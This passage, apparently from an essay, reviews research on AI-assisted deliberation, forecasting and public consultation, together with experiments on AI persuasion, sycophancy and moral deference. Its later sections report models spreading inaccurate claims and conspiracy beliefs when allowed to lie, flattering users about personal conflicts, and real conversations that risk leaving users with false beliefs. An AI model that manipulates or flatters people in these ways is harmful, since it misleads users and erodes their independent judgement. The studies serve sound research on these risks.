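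A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* thought neither side had a fair chance. The commenter calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. More time might have raised both scores.

Models do much better at research judgement when they can run experiments and see the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same in every test, wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 got as far as the best human expert on each problem with 2.3 times less computing, though with only eight problems the true factor could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 4.4. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

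The two tests measure different parts of research, so the comparison isn't exact. TasteVal supplies the problem, whereas a researcher comparing two proposals has to judge whether the problem is worth solving. The panel's work is more like the second task, because the panel can't try twenty property laws under the same conditions and keep the one that works best.

### Lagging skill or disputed answers

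The contrast is even sharper in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with known answers, and says the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof came via Claude, as Mowshowitz mentioned in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

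| Test | What decides who is right | Best AI result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest level of FrontierMath | Known answers | 98% | – |
| Decision theory questions | Known answers | 98% | Maximum of 100% |
| TasteVal | Results of experiments | 2.3 times as efficient | Best expert on each problem |
| ForecastBench | Later events | Roughly level | Superforecasters' median |
| Conceptual Reasoning Index | Mostly experts' ratings | 73.6 | Realistic maximum of about 91 |
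| TASTE | Experts' preferences | 60% | 77% for other experts |

The table broadly fits Dai's theory. MacAskill's experience with the saturation view fits too, since he credited ChatGPT Pro with help on the view's mathematics. But this is one philosopher's account of his own work, and it doesn't compare the result with how he would have done without the model. The decision theory questions show the same pattern within philosophy, because AI has almost mastered the ones with correct answers.

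But the last two rows, unlike the others, measure how often AI agrees with certain experts, who may be wrong. A model with better judgement than all ten researchers in TASTE would often disagree with them and lose marks for it. In a forecasting contest, events would eventually show that the model had been right.

Disagreement among experts can't explain the whole gap, however. If their preferences had been arbitrary, other researchers could not have matched them 77% of the time, so those researchers saw something in the proposals that the models missed. Some of this may have been shared taste, because all ten came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, where people probably have similar ideas about what good work looks like. A model could fail to match that taste without being a worse judge of research.

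Better evidence of weak judgement comes from mistakes that don't depend on the experts' opinions. A proposal doesn't improve because it appears first, so a model that changes its mind when the order changes must be wrong at least once. Readers can also check the mistake about Aunt Dahlia without trusting the three experts, because they can follow the reasoning and see that the first premise only reports a belief. Both mistakes show a lack of skill, although Claude Opus 4 is now an old model.

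Recordings of the researchers' discussions help explain why they disagreed. In 37% of cases, the cause was a misreading, a confusing text, uncertainty about how far a proposal had to answer the question, or ignorance of earlier work. Careful reading could resolve most of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, which research could test. Only 21% came from giving different weight to a proposal's importance, novelty and chances of success, the cause closest to the disagreements about values that the panel would face. Much of the difficulty of TASTE therefore comes from missing information about research, so a model that fails at it could still be useful in a debate about ethics.

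The results on arguments also suggest that AI does better on some hard-to-check questions than on others. Opus 5 is at least two thirds of the way to the realistic maximum on arguments, while Fable 5, with 60% on TASTE, is a little over a third of the way from guesswork to the experts' 77%. If most models can judge an objection fairly well but can't identify promising plans, the panel could use AI to test its reasoning long before it could ask AI what to recommend.

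Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to approach the realistic maximum for judging arguments by about August 2027. A strict pause on training that began now might prevent that improvement, or mean that it had to come from better software around existing models. But reaching the maximum would show only that a model rates objections about as reliably as another expert, not whether it could think of an objection that all sixty members of the panel had missed.

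## Experiments and public trials in which AI helps people deliberate

A model that rates objections well is useful to a citizens' panel only if the members think better when they use it, and researchers can't learn that by testing the model alone. They have therefore run experiments in which people discuss politics, forecast events or examine their own opinions with help from AI. Most of these experiments measured agreement, accuracy or the quality of the conversation. Better moral reflection is harder to measure, and people can come to agree without it.

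### The Habermas Machine

The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) of Google DeepMind presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. The machine works as a mediator who meets everyone privately, so the participants never talk to one another. If five members of the panel used it to discuss AI property, the process would go like this:

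1. Each member writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts possible group statements from the five paragraphs.
3. A second model predicts, from each member's paragraph, how that member would rank the drafts.
4. Software combines the predicted rankings, as in an election, and keeps the winning draft. It repeats the process until it has several winners.
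5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each member criticises that statement in private. The machine writes revised versions, the members rank those, and finally they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), which studies the system's voting step, the machine picks each statement from sixteen drafts, and people rank four statements at a time. The voting rule compares drafts two at a time, so near-copies can't split the vote. Suppose three members want AI systems to own property only through a trustee, two want a ban, and the model has written three almost identical trustee drafts. If each member voted for one favourite, each trustee draft might get one vote and the ban would win with two. In a pairwise comparison, every trustee draft beats the ban three to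 two.

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five, who spent about fifteen minutes on each question. In 75 groups, a sixth person acted as mediator and wrote a competing statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine would compare with professional mediators. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the group's opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

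To measure division, Tessler and colleagues subtracted the minority's share of each group from the majority's. A five-person group split three to two scores 20 points, and if one member of the minority switches sides, it scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points after people used the machine, roughly equivalent to one such switch in every five groups. In another 75 groups, people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not change.

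That difference may not be due to the AI. In the rounds where a group preferred the human mediator's statement, its members' views converged by a similar amount. The effect may come from having a well-written compromise, which a person can also produce, though it takes a person minutes and the AI seconds.

The machine's statements represented minorities fairly well. People in the minority made up 29% of the members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the round of criticism. But people's own views still moved mostly towards the majority, which grew in about 30% of the rounds that began with a disagreement, while the minority grew in 20 to 26%.

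The team repeated the experiment with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change. Unlike a normal citizens' assembly, the experiment had no expert witnesses and no time for establishing facts, and the machine does not check facts. If all five panel members wrongly believed that the law lets only human beings own property, the machine would help them agree on a statement that assumes this.

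The system was built on Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, with extra training on participants' rankings. In the team's comparison, it did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger, newer model given only instructions. So people could keep improving this kind of help during a ban on large training runs by collecting more rankings.

### Agreement and shared reasoning

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, calls the Habermas Machine's result "underdetermined". Rankings of statements can't show whether the participants worked through their differences or the machine found wording that everyone could accept without thinking much about anyone else's reasons.

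Flechtner suggests using the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists have applied to nineteen citizens' assemblies and similar events. Before and after a discussion, each participant rates a list of considerations, such as "property exists to protect its owner's interests", and ranks a few policies. For every pair of participants, researchers calculate how closely their ratings of the considerations correlate (*c*) and how closely their rankings of the policies do (*p*). With *n* pairs, the index is

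1 − (2/*n*) × the sum of |*c* − *p*| over all pairs.

A high score means that people who weigh the considerations similarly also favour similar policies, and that people who disagree about policy do so because they weigh the considerations differently. Suppose the correlation between two panel members is only 0.2, both in how they weigh the considerations and in how they rank the policies. Because the two correlations are equal, the pair scores 1. A skilfully worded compromise then raises the correlation between their policy rankings to 0.9, while they weigh the considerations as differently as before. The gap between the correlations is now 0.7, so their score falls to −0.4, even though they agree far more about policy.

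The index can also rise without members coming to agree. If two members rank the policies differently (0.2) but seem to weigh the considerations alike (0.8), they score −0.2. A discussion might show them that they had been weighing the considerations differently. If the second figure then fell to 0.3, they would score 0.8 and still want different laws, but each would understand why. A high score doesn't prove that anyone's reasons are good, since two people can be consistently wrong.

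In twelve real assemblies, the index rose by about 0.10 on average. Flechtner also had groups of five AI agents debate the same topics, and there it rose by only 0.03, even when their instructions spelled out the norms of good deliberation. Yet the agents' conversations scored almost as high as human ones on an automatic measure of respect, justification and engagement, at 2.94 against 2.98 on a scale from 0 to 4. The experiment shows that a discussion can sound excellent without its participants reasoning together much better. It doesn't show that AI mediation fails people, because the participants were all AI agents. Researchers could test whether the Habermas Machine helps people reason together better by giving its users the same survey before and after.

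A more basic objection is that agreement is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's 2025 argument that Habermas himself did not want discussions designed to end in consensus. Tessler and colleagues had anticipated something like this in their original paper, pointing out that a group statement can describe a disagreement and that people may endorse it as a fair record without giving up their own view.

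*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. That would be a serious problem for a panel on AI property, because the sceptics who declined would be the most likely to oppose AI property.

### Larger groups and AI stand-ins

The experiments used small groups, in which a human mediator can still compete with an AI. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same team, proposes a way to include a thousand people. They would sit at a hundred virtual tables of ten, and the machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. The team is concerned that nobody can easily tell whether a summary of a thousand opinions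 is accurate or includes some that no one held. Letting participants inspect the statements at every level would help with this. The team also warns that statements written to please so many people might be short and bland. The scheme still needs testing.

Such a scheme speeds up the mediator's work, but the participants still have to read, write and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this as the remaining limit and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. That would remove the steps that still take place at human speed, but when a representative listens to other people and comes to accept a new view, the person it represents has not done so herself. Flechtner's results also give reason to doubt that the representatives would reason together well.

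### Forecasting with an assistant

Forecasting experiments have a clearer measure of success, because researchers can check the predictions against what happened. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people to predict six numbers about five weeks ahead, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December. They randomly gave each person one of three assistants. Two were versions of GPT-4 Turbo, one told to reason like a superforecaster and the other told to be overconfident and ignore how often similar things had happened. The third, for the control group, was an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

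People with the good assistant had errors 24% smaller than the control group's, and people with the deliberately bad one did just as well, with errors 28% smaller. When the researchers left out a question about Bitcoin that had distorted the results, errors were 41% smaller with the good assistant and 29% smaller with the bad one, so good advice probably did help more. It is still odd that the bad advice helped at all, since the bad assistant's own answer to the question about refugees and migrants was nearly six times the true figure.

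*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the experiment did not isolate the reason. The assistants may mainly have prevented wild guesses. Participants could type any number they liked, and on some questions a few extreme answers made the groups' average errors differ by up to a factor of a thousand before the researchers trimmed those answers. Someone with no idea how many commercial flights operate in a day may benefit even from a poor estimate. If so, the assistants improved people's answers without improving their reasoning much.

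Models have improved a lot since 2023, and many can now forecast better alone than most people can with help. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) is a pilot study of how well people forecast with such models. People worked in teams of three on questions from a prediction market, some with AI and some without, and each person entered a separate forecast. The errors below are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so answering 50% every time would score 25.

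| Who made the forecast | People | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who argued back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 5.5 |
| The market | – | 3.5 |

The 42 people with AI had an average error of 13.6, barely lower than that of the people without it and more than twice that of the AI alone. Those who used the AI to confirm a guess they already had did worse than if they had answered 50% to every question. The few who used it to challenge their thinking were nearly as accurate as the market. They also scored higher than the others on curiosity, intellectual humility and readiness to take another person's perspective.

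Two of these groups had only nine people, and Ming sorted participants by style afterwards, so the study can't show that arguing with the AI caused the better forecasts. Curious, humble people may just be better forecasters. Still, the pattern is a warning for the panel. If members ask a model how much capital AI systems will own in thirty years, they may do best to accept its estimate unless they are prepared to examine it properly. Using the estimate to support a number they already like could be worse than having no model.

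### Models that ask questions

Ming also gave thirty people a model that gave no answers and only prompted them to reason. Nine of them argued back and forth with it, a slightly larger share than in the main group, though with so few people this could easily be chance. Those who might otherwise have copied the AI's answer forecast no better than people without AI. Nearly everybody disliked the model, with satisfaction at about 1 or 2 out of 10.

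Questions may work better where there is no answer to copy. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the Socratic assistant that Lara and Deckers had proposed. They recruited 1,173 Americans to discuss facial recognition by police, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) or an end to federal funding for public broadcasting. For seven minutes beforehand, some talked to a model that asked what they believed, knew and were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The participants then discussed the policy by text in groups of three.

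The groups that had talked to the AI had better discussions, as measured by an index of giving reasons, showing respect and trying to find agreement. About 62% of them scored above the median video group, where 50% would mean no effect. The AI improved discussions only in groups whose members disagreed at the start.

Writing alone did not improve the discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did. So during a pause meant to give people time to think, those who think alone may only become more attached to their opinions.

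The benefits of the AI's questions were modest in other ways. Before the discussion, people who had talked to the AI said they understood their opponents' reasons better than the other groups did. Afterwards, most of the differences had faded, since talking to real opponents had much the same effect. All three groups changed their opinions by about the same amount overall, but for people who had talked to the AI, more of that change came before the discussion. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI did not steer anyone. It also means that the questions led people to reconsider earlier but did not make them reconsider more.

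The scores also have a weakness, because the same model, Google's Gemma 4, asked the questions and graded the discussions. It may have favoured the style of talk it had encouraged. The researchers compared its grades with another model's and had people check 108 messages, which makes a large bias less likely. But the index measures how people talk, and Flechtner's AI agents also did well on a similar measure. A survey of considerations and policies would have given more evidence about whether the groups reasoned better.

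*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) reviews several other experiments that had similar results with different methods. Argyle and colleagues (2023) had a model suggest more considerate wording to people arguing with a political opponent. The conversations improved and people felt better understood, but their views on the policy didn't change. Enríquez (2025) had a model ask people for the arguments behind their position without giving them any new information. Their positions became less extreme. Their arguments got no better, so the change apparently came from taking other people's perspectives into account.

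Whether that counts as better moral reflection depends on how well founded people's original views were. A panel member who becomes less certain that AI systems should never own property has improved her judgement if she had overlooked something. But if her original view was well founded, she may just have become less willing to defend it.

### A tool for deep moral disagreement

For some disagreements, a more moderate position isn't an obvious improvement. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers subjects such as abortion, war and immigration, where people start from incompatible values and often see their position as part of who they are. Many avoid discussing them because they could lose friends or damage their reputation. The researchers built a prototype called CONSIDER, in which people can face a serious opponent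 in private.

CONSIDER's design follows the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who gave three reasons for listening to people one disagrees with. They may be right, they may be wrong but hold part of the truth, and even if they are entirely wrong, answering them helps a person understand her own view better and keeps it from becoming "dead dogma". None of these benefits requires anyone to change sides, so CONSIDER doesn't aim for agreement.

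Suppose it covered AI property, and the panel member whose faith reserves ownership for persons tried it. She would pick a specific question, perhaps whether an AI may inherit a house. She would then answer a model's questions about what she believes, why, and how strongly, and correct its summary of her answers. A second model would use the summary to write a profile of an opponent, with values, firm commitments and a main reason for rejecting her view. A third would argue from that profile and use questions to try to find out whether the two sides disagree about facts or values. Finally, other models would analyse the conversation and show her where the two sides agreed and how much uncertainty she had admitted.

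The separate profile gives the opponent a fixed position that doesn't depend on how she argues. If a single model made up the opposing view during the conversation, it might soften that view into something more agreeable to her, or just state the opposite of what she said.

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have not tested whether CONSIDER affects people's understanding. Sixteen experts tried it in February 2026 and helped identify what could go wrong. People might treat the conversation as a contest, or become more entrenched in their views because the challenge felt like an attack. They might adopt the model's summary of their beliefs in place of their own words. They might come to prefer an opponent that never gets offended, and talk even less to the neighbours they disagree with. The prototype cannot look up evidence, so it cannot help much when the disagreement turns out to be about facts.

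### Public trials

Public consultation can go well without AI, but it can be slow. Tessler and colleagues (2026) describe how the United States changed its rules for deciding who receives a donated kidney. Patients, doctors and advocates argued about how to balance medical urgency, time on the waiting list and the extra years a recipient might live. The new formula weighs ten factors and won wide praise, but the process took twenty years.

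Several governments have used Pol.is to try to speed up public consultation. Pol.is is an open-source website where people post short statements and vote on one another's. Its software groups people who vote alike and identifies statements that are popular across the groups. Users can't reply to each other directly, which prevents many quarrels but also means no one can answer an objection.

In 2015, Taiwan used Pol.is to consult the public about Uber, whose drivers were competing with licensed taxis. Participants from opposing camps agreed on points such as insurance and proper licences for drivers, and the government drew on these when it wrote its rules. The AI involved was simple statistics, far less advanced than a language model.

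In 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry held an online assembly on fraud and false information. It texted 200,000 random phone numbers and selected about 450 respondents who together resembled the population. The participants met by video in small groups, on a Stanford University platform that automatically manages speaking turns and the agenda. They favoured making online platforms verify who pays for advertisements, and parliament passed a law that summer that included such a requirement. But fake advertisements showing the faces of well-known people were already a public scandal, so parliament might have passed something similar anyway.

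Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county ran a larger exercise in early 2025 to find out what residents wanted from the next 25 years. Over about a month, nearly 8,000 people took part, posting some 4,000 ideas on Pol.is and casting more than a million votes. Google's language models sorted the ideas by topic and summarised where people agreed, far faster than local officials could have. More than half of the ideas were supported by at least 80% of the people who voted on them. The results were not binding, but they went into the area's long-term plan.

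The AI in Bowling Green did roughly what the panel needs for its four thousand letters, and this is probably the best evidence that AI can do such work for a real government. But it is weak evidence about whether AI helps people reflect. The 8,000 participants cast a million votes, or about 130 each, which would take about twenty minutes at ten seconds a vote. The county learned which ideas were already popular, but didn't measure whether anyone reconsidered their views. The participants were also volunteers, and people with little time or no interest in local politics were probably less likely to join.

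None of these trials had a control group, so nobody knows what the same people would have concluded without the software. The panel on AI property is too small to find out, even if it gave AI to only half its members. Its sixty members make only twenty groups of three, and Li and colleagues needed about 130 groups in each condition to have a good chance of detecting an effect of the size they found. A consultation as large as Bowling Green's could test this, because 8,000 people would make more than 2,600 such groups.

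## Experiments and usage records on persuasion, flattery and deference

The AI systems in those trials were meant to help people deliberate. Similar models can also mislead people, flatter them or do their thinking for them. If that happens often, premise 4 fails, and the panel might reflect worse in a month with AI than in a month without it.

### Reasons, manipulation, flattery and deference

Suppose a member of the panel on AI property believes that only human beings can own things. A model tells her that companies can too, she looks it up, and she changes her mind. This is persuasion by good reasons, and she could repeat the argument to a neighbour. The model could also have changed her mind by inventing a court ruling in favour of AI property. That would be manipulation, because it bypasses her judgement instead of giving her real reasons to weigh.

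Sycophancy makes a member more confident in the view she already held. For example, she asks whether she was rude to another member that morning, and the model praises her honesty because that is what she wants to hear. She defers to the model if it recommends that AI systems own property only through a trustee and she votes for that without reading the explanation.

Deference can be sensible when the adviser has a good record, as in Ming's forecasting study. But a model has no such record on moral questions. The government also convened the panel to learn what citizens think after reflecting, and it can't learn that from members who copy an answer.

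### How far AI can move political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the largest experiments on AI persuasion. The researchers had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position, across a total of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, agreement afterward was 9.4 points higher than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

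Models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims, accurate or not. Telling them to give information worked better than telling them to tell stories or appeal to moral values, and tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than a point. But the settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The researchers checked 466,769 claims, largely with the help of AI, and rated 81% of them accurate. The average conversation contained about six claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate. In the most persuasive setup, a conversation contained about 22 claims, of which 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate.

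The inaccuracy was probably a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but persuaded people no better.

Persuasiveness depended less on a model's size than on how its developer finished training it. The researchers estimated that training with ten times as much computing would raise persuasiveness by 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released less than eight months apart, differed by 3.5 points, and the more persuasive one made far more inaccurate claims. A small open model became about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o when it wrote at least twelve replies at each turn and sent the one that another model predicted would be most persuasive. So a ban on large training runs would not stop AI from becoming more persuasive.

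In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more. Practice against the AI did not significantly help the debaters. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

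The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It replied in less than a second with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the debaters who had practised against it. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

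All these models had instructions to persuade, so the experiments show what AI can do for a lobbyist, not what an ordinary assistant does unprompted. The government could give its panel a model with neutral instructions, but it would find it harder to keep members away from the models that banks and campaign groups offered them at home.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Suppose the panel's support for AI property averages 40 out of 100, and every member talks to a model that argues for it. If members reacted like these participants, the average would be about 53 that evening, 45 after a month and 42 after ten months.

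If a panel has a year, most of the effect of one persuasive conversation can therefore wear off before it votes, whereas a panel with a month may vote while still under its influence. Extra time has this advantage even if the panel gets no more work done. The advantage is limited because members may forget sound arguments just as quickly, and someone who talks to the same model every day never gets the ten-month break.

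### The same method for true and false beliefs

Persuasive AI can also help people correct mistakes. In experiments published in 2024, conversations with a model weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% on average, and the effect had not noticeably faded two months later. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to find out why in *Just the Facts*. In the first of their two experiments, 1,290 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, rated their belief from 0 to 100, then discussed the theory with a version of GPT-4 that argued against it. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

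| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| They told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| They presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| They told the AI to inform and not to persuade | 11.6 |
| They told the AI to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| They told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

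Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that made a clear difference. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so the other changes may have had smaller effects. In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 among people who talked to the AI about something else, such as cats and dogs. About 23% of those who had leaned towards believing their theory ended up leaning against it. People with little trust in AI also changed their minds, though somewhat less.

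Here the way AI persuaded people came close to persuasion by good reasons. A model that can answer each panel member's misconceptions about company law would be a real help. Costello and colleagues suggest that people might do just as well with the same evidence to hand, but no human expert knows enough about every theory a participant might bring up.

The same method works about as well for spreading false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. The model was allowed to lie unless otherwise noted in the table.

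| Model | Change in belief when it argued against the theory | Change in belief when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its safeguards | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o with its usual safeguards | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

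In the GPT-4o experiments that allowed lying, people who had talked to the model promoting the theory rated its arguments as stronger and more informative than people who had talked to the other model rated that model's arguments. One participant put the chance that the government controls people's behaviour with chemicals sprayed from aircraft at 49% before the conversation and 99% after it.

So being manipulated can feel just like being persuaded by good reasons. The panel member who looked up company law was safe because she checked, not because the argument seemed sound to her. Hardly anyone can look up dozens of claims in a fifteen-minute conversation.

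More encouragingly, models that argued against a theory produced more of the very large changes of mind than models that argued for one. In the experiment with the four newest models, people were also more careful about what they would say in public. After a model argued against a theory, the share willing to post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, while models that promoted a theory raised that share much less, or not at all. Panel members have to defend their views aloud in front of fifty-nine others, which may lead them to drop some of what they have picked up in private.

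Instructing the model to be accurate cut its ability to mislead by about two thirds, partly because it sometimes argued against the conspiracy theory instead of for it. The model could still mislead with true statements by leaving out relevant facts. This is a greater danger for moral questions than for conspiracy theories, because fact-checking can show that the trails behind aircraft are ordinary condensation, but it can't refute a one-sided case for AI property in which every sentence is true.

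### Advice without reasons

Facts mattered a great deal when AI argued about conspiracy theories, but reasons seem to matter less when it gives moral advice. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies at the University of Kent that tested this with everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, a person has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the unselfish one).

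In the first study, 189 people read advice that GPT-4o had written. The researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a human with a doctorate in philosophy. Participants rated the human as more trustworthy but followed the advice equally in both cases.

In the second study, 490 people first asked an AI for help with problems of their own choosing, so that they could form an opinion of it before it advised them on a dilemma. Half of them got absurd answers. For example, the AI advised someone whose teammates were not doing their share to try daily interpretive dance and buy at least three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated this AI as much worse. But when it then gave ordinary advice about the dilemma, it influenced them as much as the AI that had been sensible all along.

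The third study varied the reasons given for a recommendation. Its 663 participants first answered a dilemma, then read a recommendation to take the selfish option. One group got sensible reasons, for instance that $100 could pay for something useful. Another got the recommendation followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma. The last group read that laptops may become sentient and resent a low price, and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the online sale.

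Advice with good reasons persuaded people no better than advice with no reasons. In those two groups together, the average answer moved from 25.3 to 16.9, about eight points towards selfishness. When the reasons were absurd, answers moved about seven points away from selfishness. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this backlash, so that result needs replicating. They conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and follow it if nothing looks wrong.

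However, the laptop may be an unusually bad case for finding an effect of reasons. Everybody already knows that $100 is useful, so the good reasons told people nothing new. The neutral summary ended by mentioning the $300 offer, which could have tempted people by itself. A panel member who had never considered that companies own property might respond to the reason as well as the recommendation. Still, Krügel and colleagues got a similar result in 2026 with a very different dilemma, about whether to sacrifice someone.

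If the Kent result holds for larger questions, giving people reasons won't be enough to keep them from deferring. Landes has argued that moral advisers should direct people to the reasons for a judgment so they can assess it themselves, and not just state the judgment. In his own experiment, people seem to have accepted the adviser's judgment without assessing the reasons.

### Flattery about personal conflicts

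A model can also make people more attached to the views they already hold. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested eleven leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues described a test using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They chose only posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

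In one experiment, the researchers asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with an AI. Some talked to a flattering model and others to one readier to disagree. On scales from 1 to 7, people with the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and half a point less willing to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour. Both effects were larger in a similar experiment with invented conflicts.

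The flattering model's replies mentioned the other person less and included less about that person's point of view. That may be why people were less willing to make amends. A panel member who complained to such a model about an argument with the bookkeeper would hear a lot about her own feelings and little about the bookkeeper's livelihood.

Neither of these experiments had a group that thought about the conflict alone, so the difference could come partly from good advice by the model that disagreed, not only from harm by the one that flattered. Participants also reported what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they apologised. But the published paper includes a third experiment, which brings the total to 2,405 participants, and reports that even a single conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility.

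People rated the flattering answers about 9% higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. This makes the problem harder to solve, because a model will learn to flatter if developers train it on users' ratings.

### Records of real conversations

Experiments can show that AI is able to influence people in these ways, but not how often it does. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of it in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time, and to protect users' privacy they had Claude models read and rate the conversations. They looked for three kinds of risk:

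- The user might come away with false beliefs, for example because the model confirms that colleagues are spying on her.
- The user might let the model make moral judgements for her, such as whether she is a good person.
- The user might hand over actions that express her values, for example by sending her partner messages that the model wrote.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with a hundred million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these cases. The model usually created this risk by agreeing with what the user already thought, and less often by inventing something.

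Moderate risks were much more common, and their rate depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with about 5% on society and culture and under 1% on software development, which made up some 40% of all use. The panel's work is closest to society and culture. If its sixty members each had twenty conversations about AI property, and the 5% rate applied, about sixty of those 1,200 conversations would carry such a risk.

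Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who regretted sending a message and wrote that "it wasn't me". People had adopted and acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. The researchers found no case in which a user had clearly taken on a moral judgement that was not their own. This offers little reassurance, because such a case would show up only if the user noticed the change and came back to tell the model. The people in Kent who followed advice without reasons would have left no sign of it in a transcript either.

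The records also cover only one company's product, and each conversation stands alone, so nobody can see what the user believed before or did afterwards. More than 95% of Claude's ratings came within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. Moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations on which users had sent feedback, but the researchers can't say whether the models changed or the people sending feedback did. Users gave these riskier conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which agrees with what Cheng and colleagues found in the laboratory.

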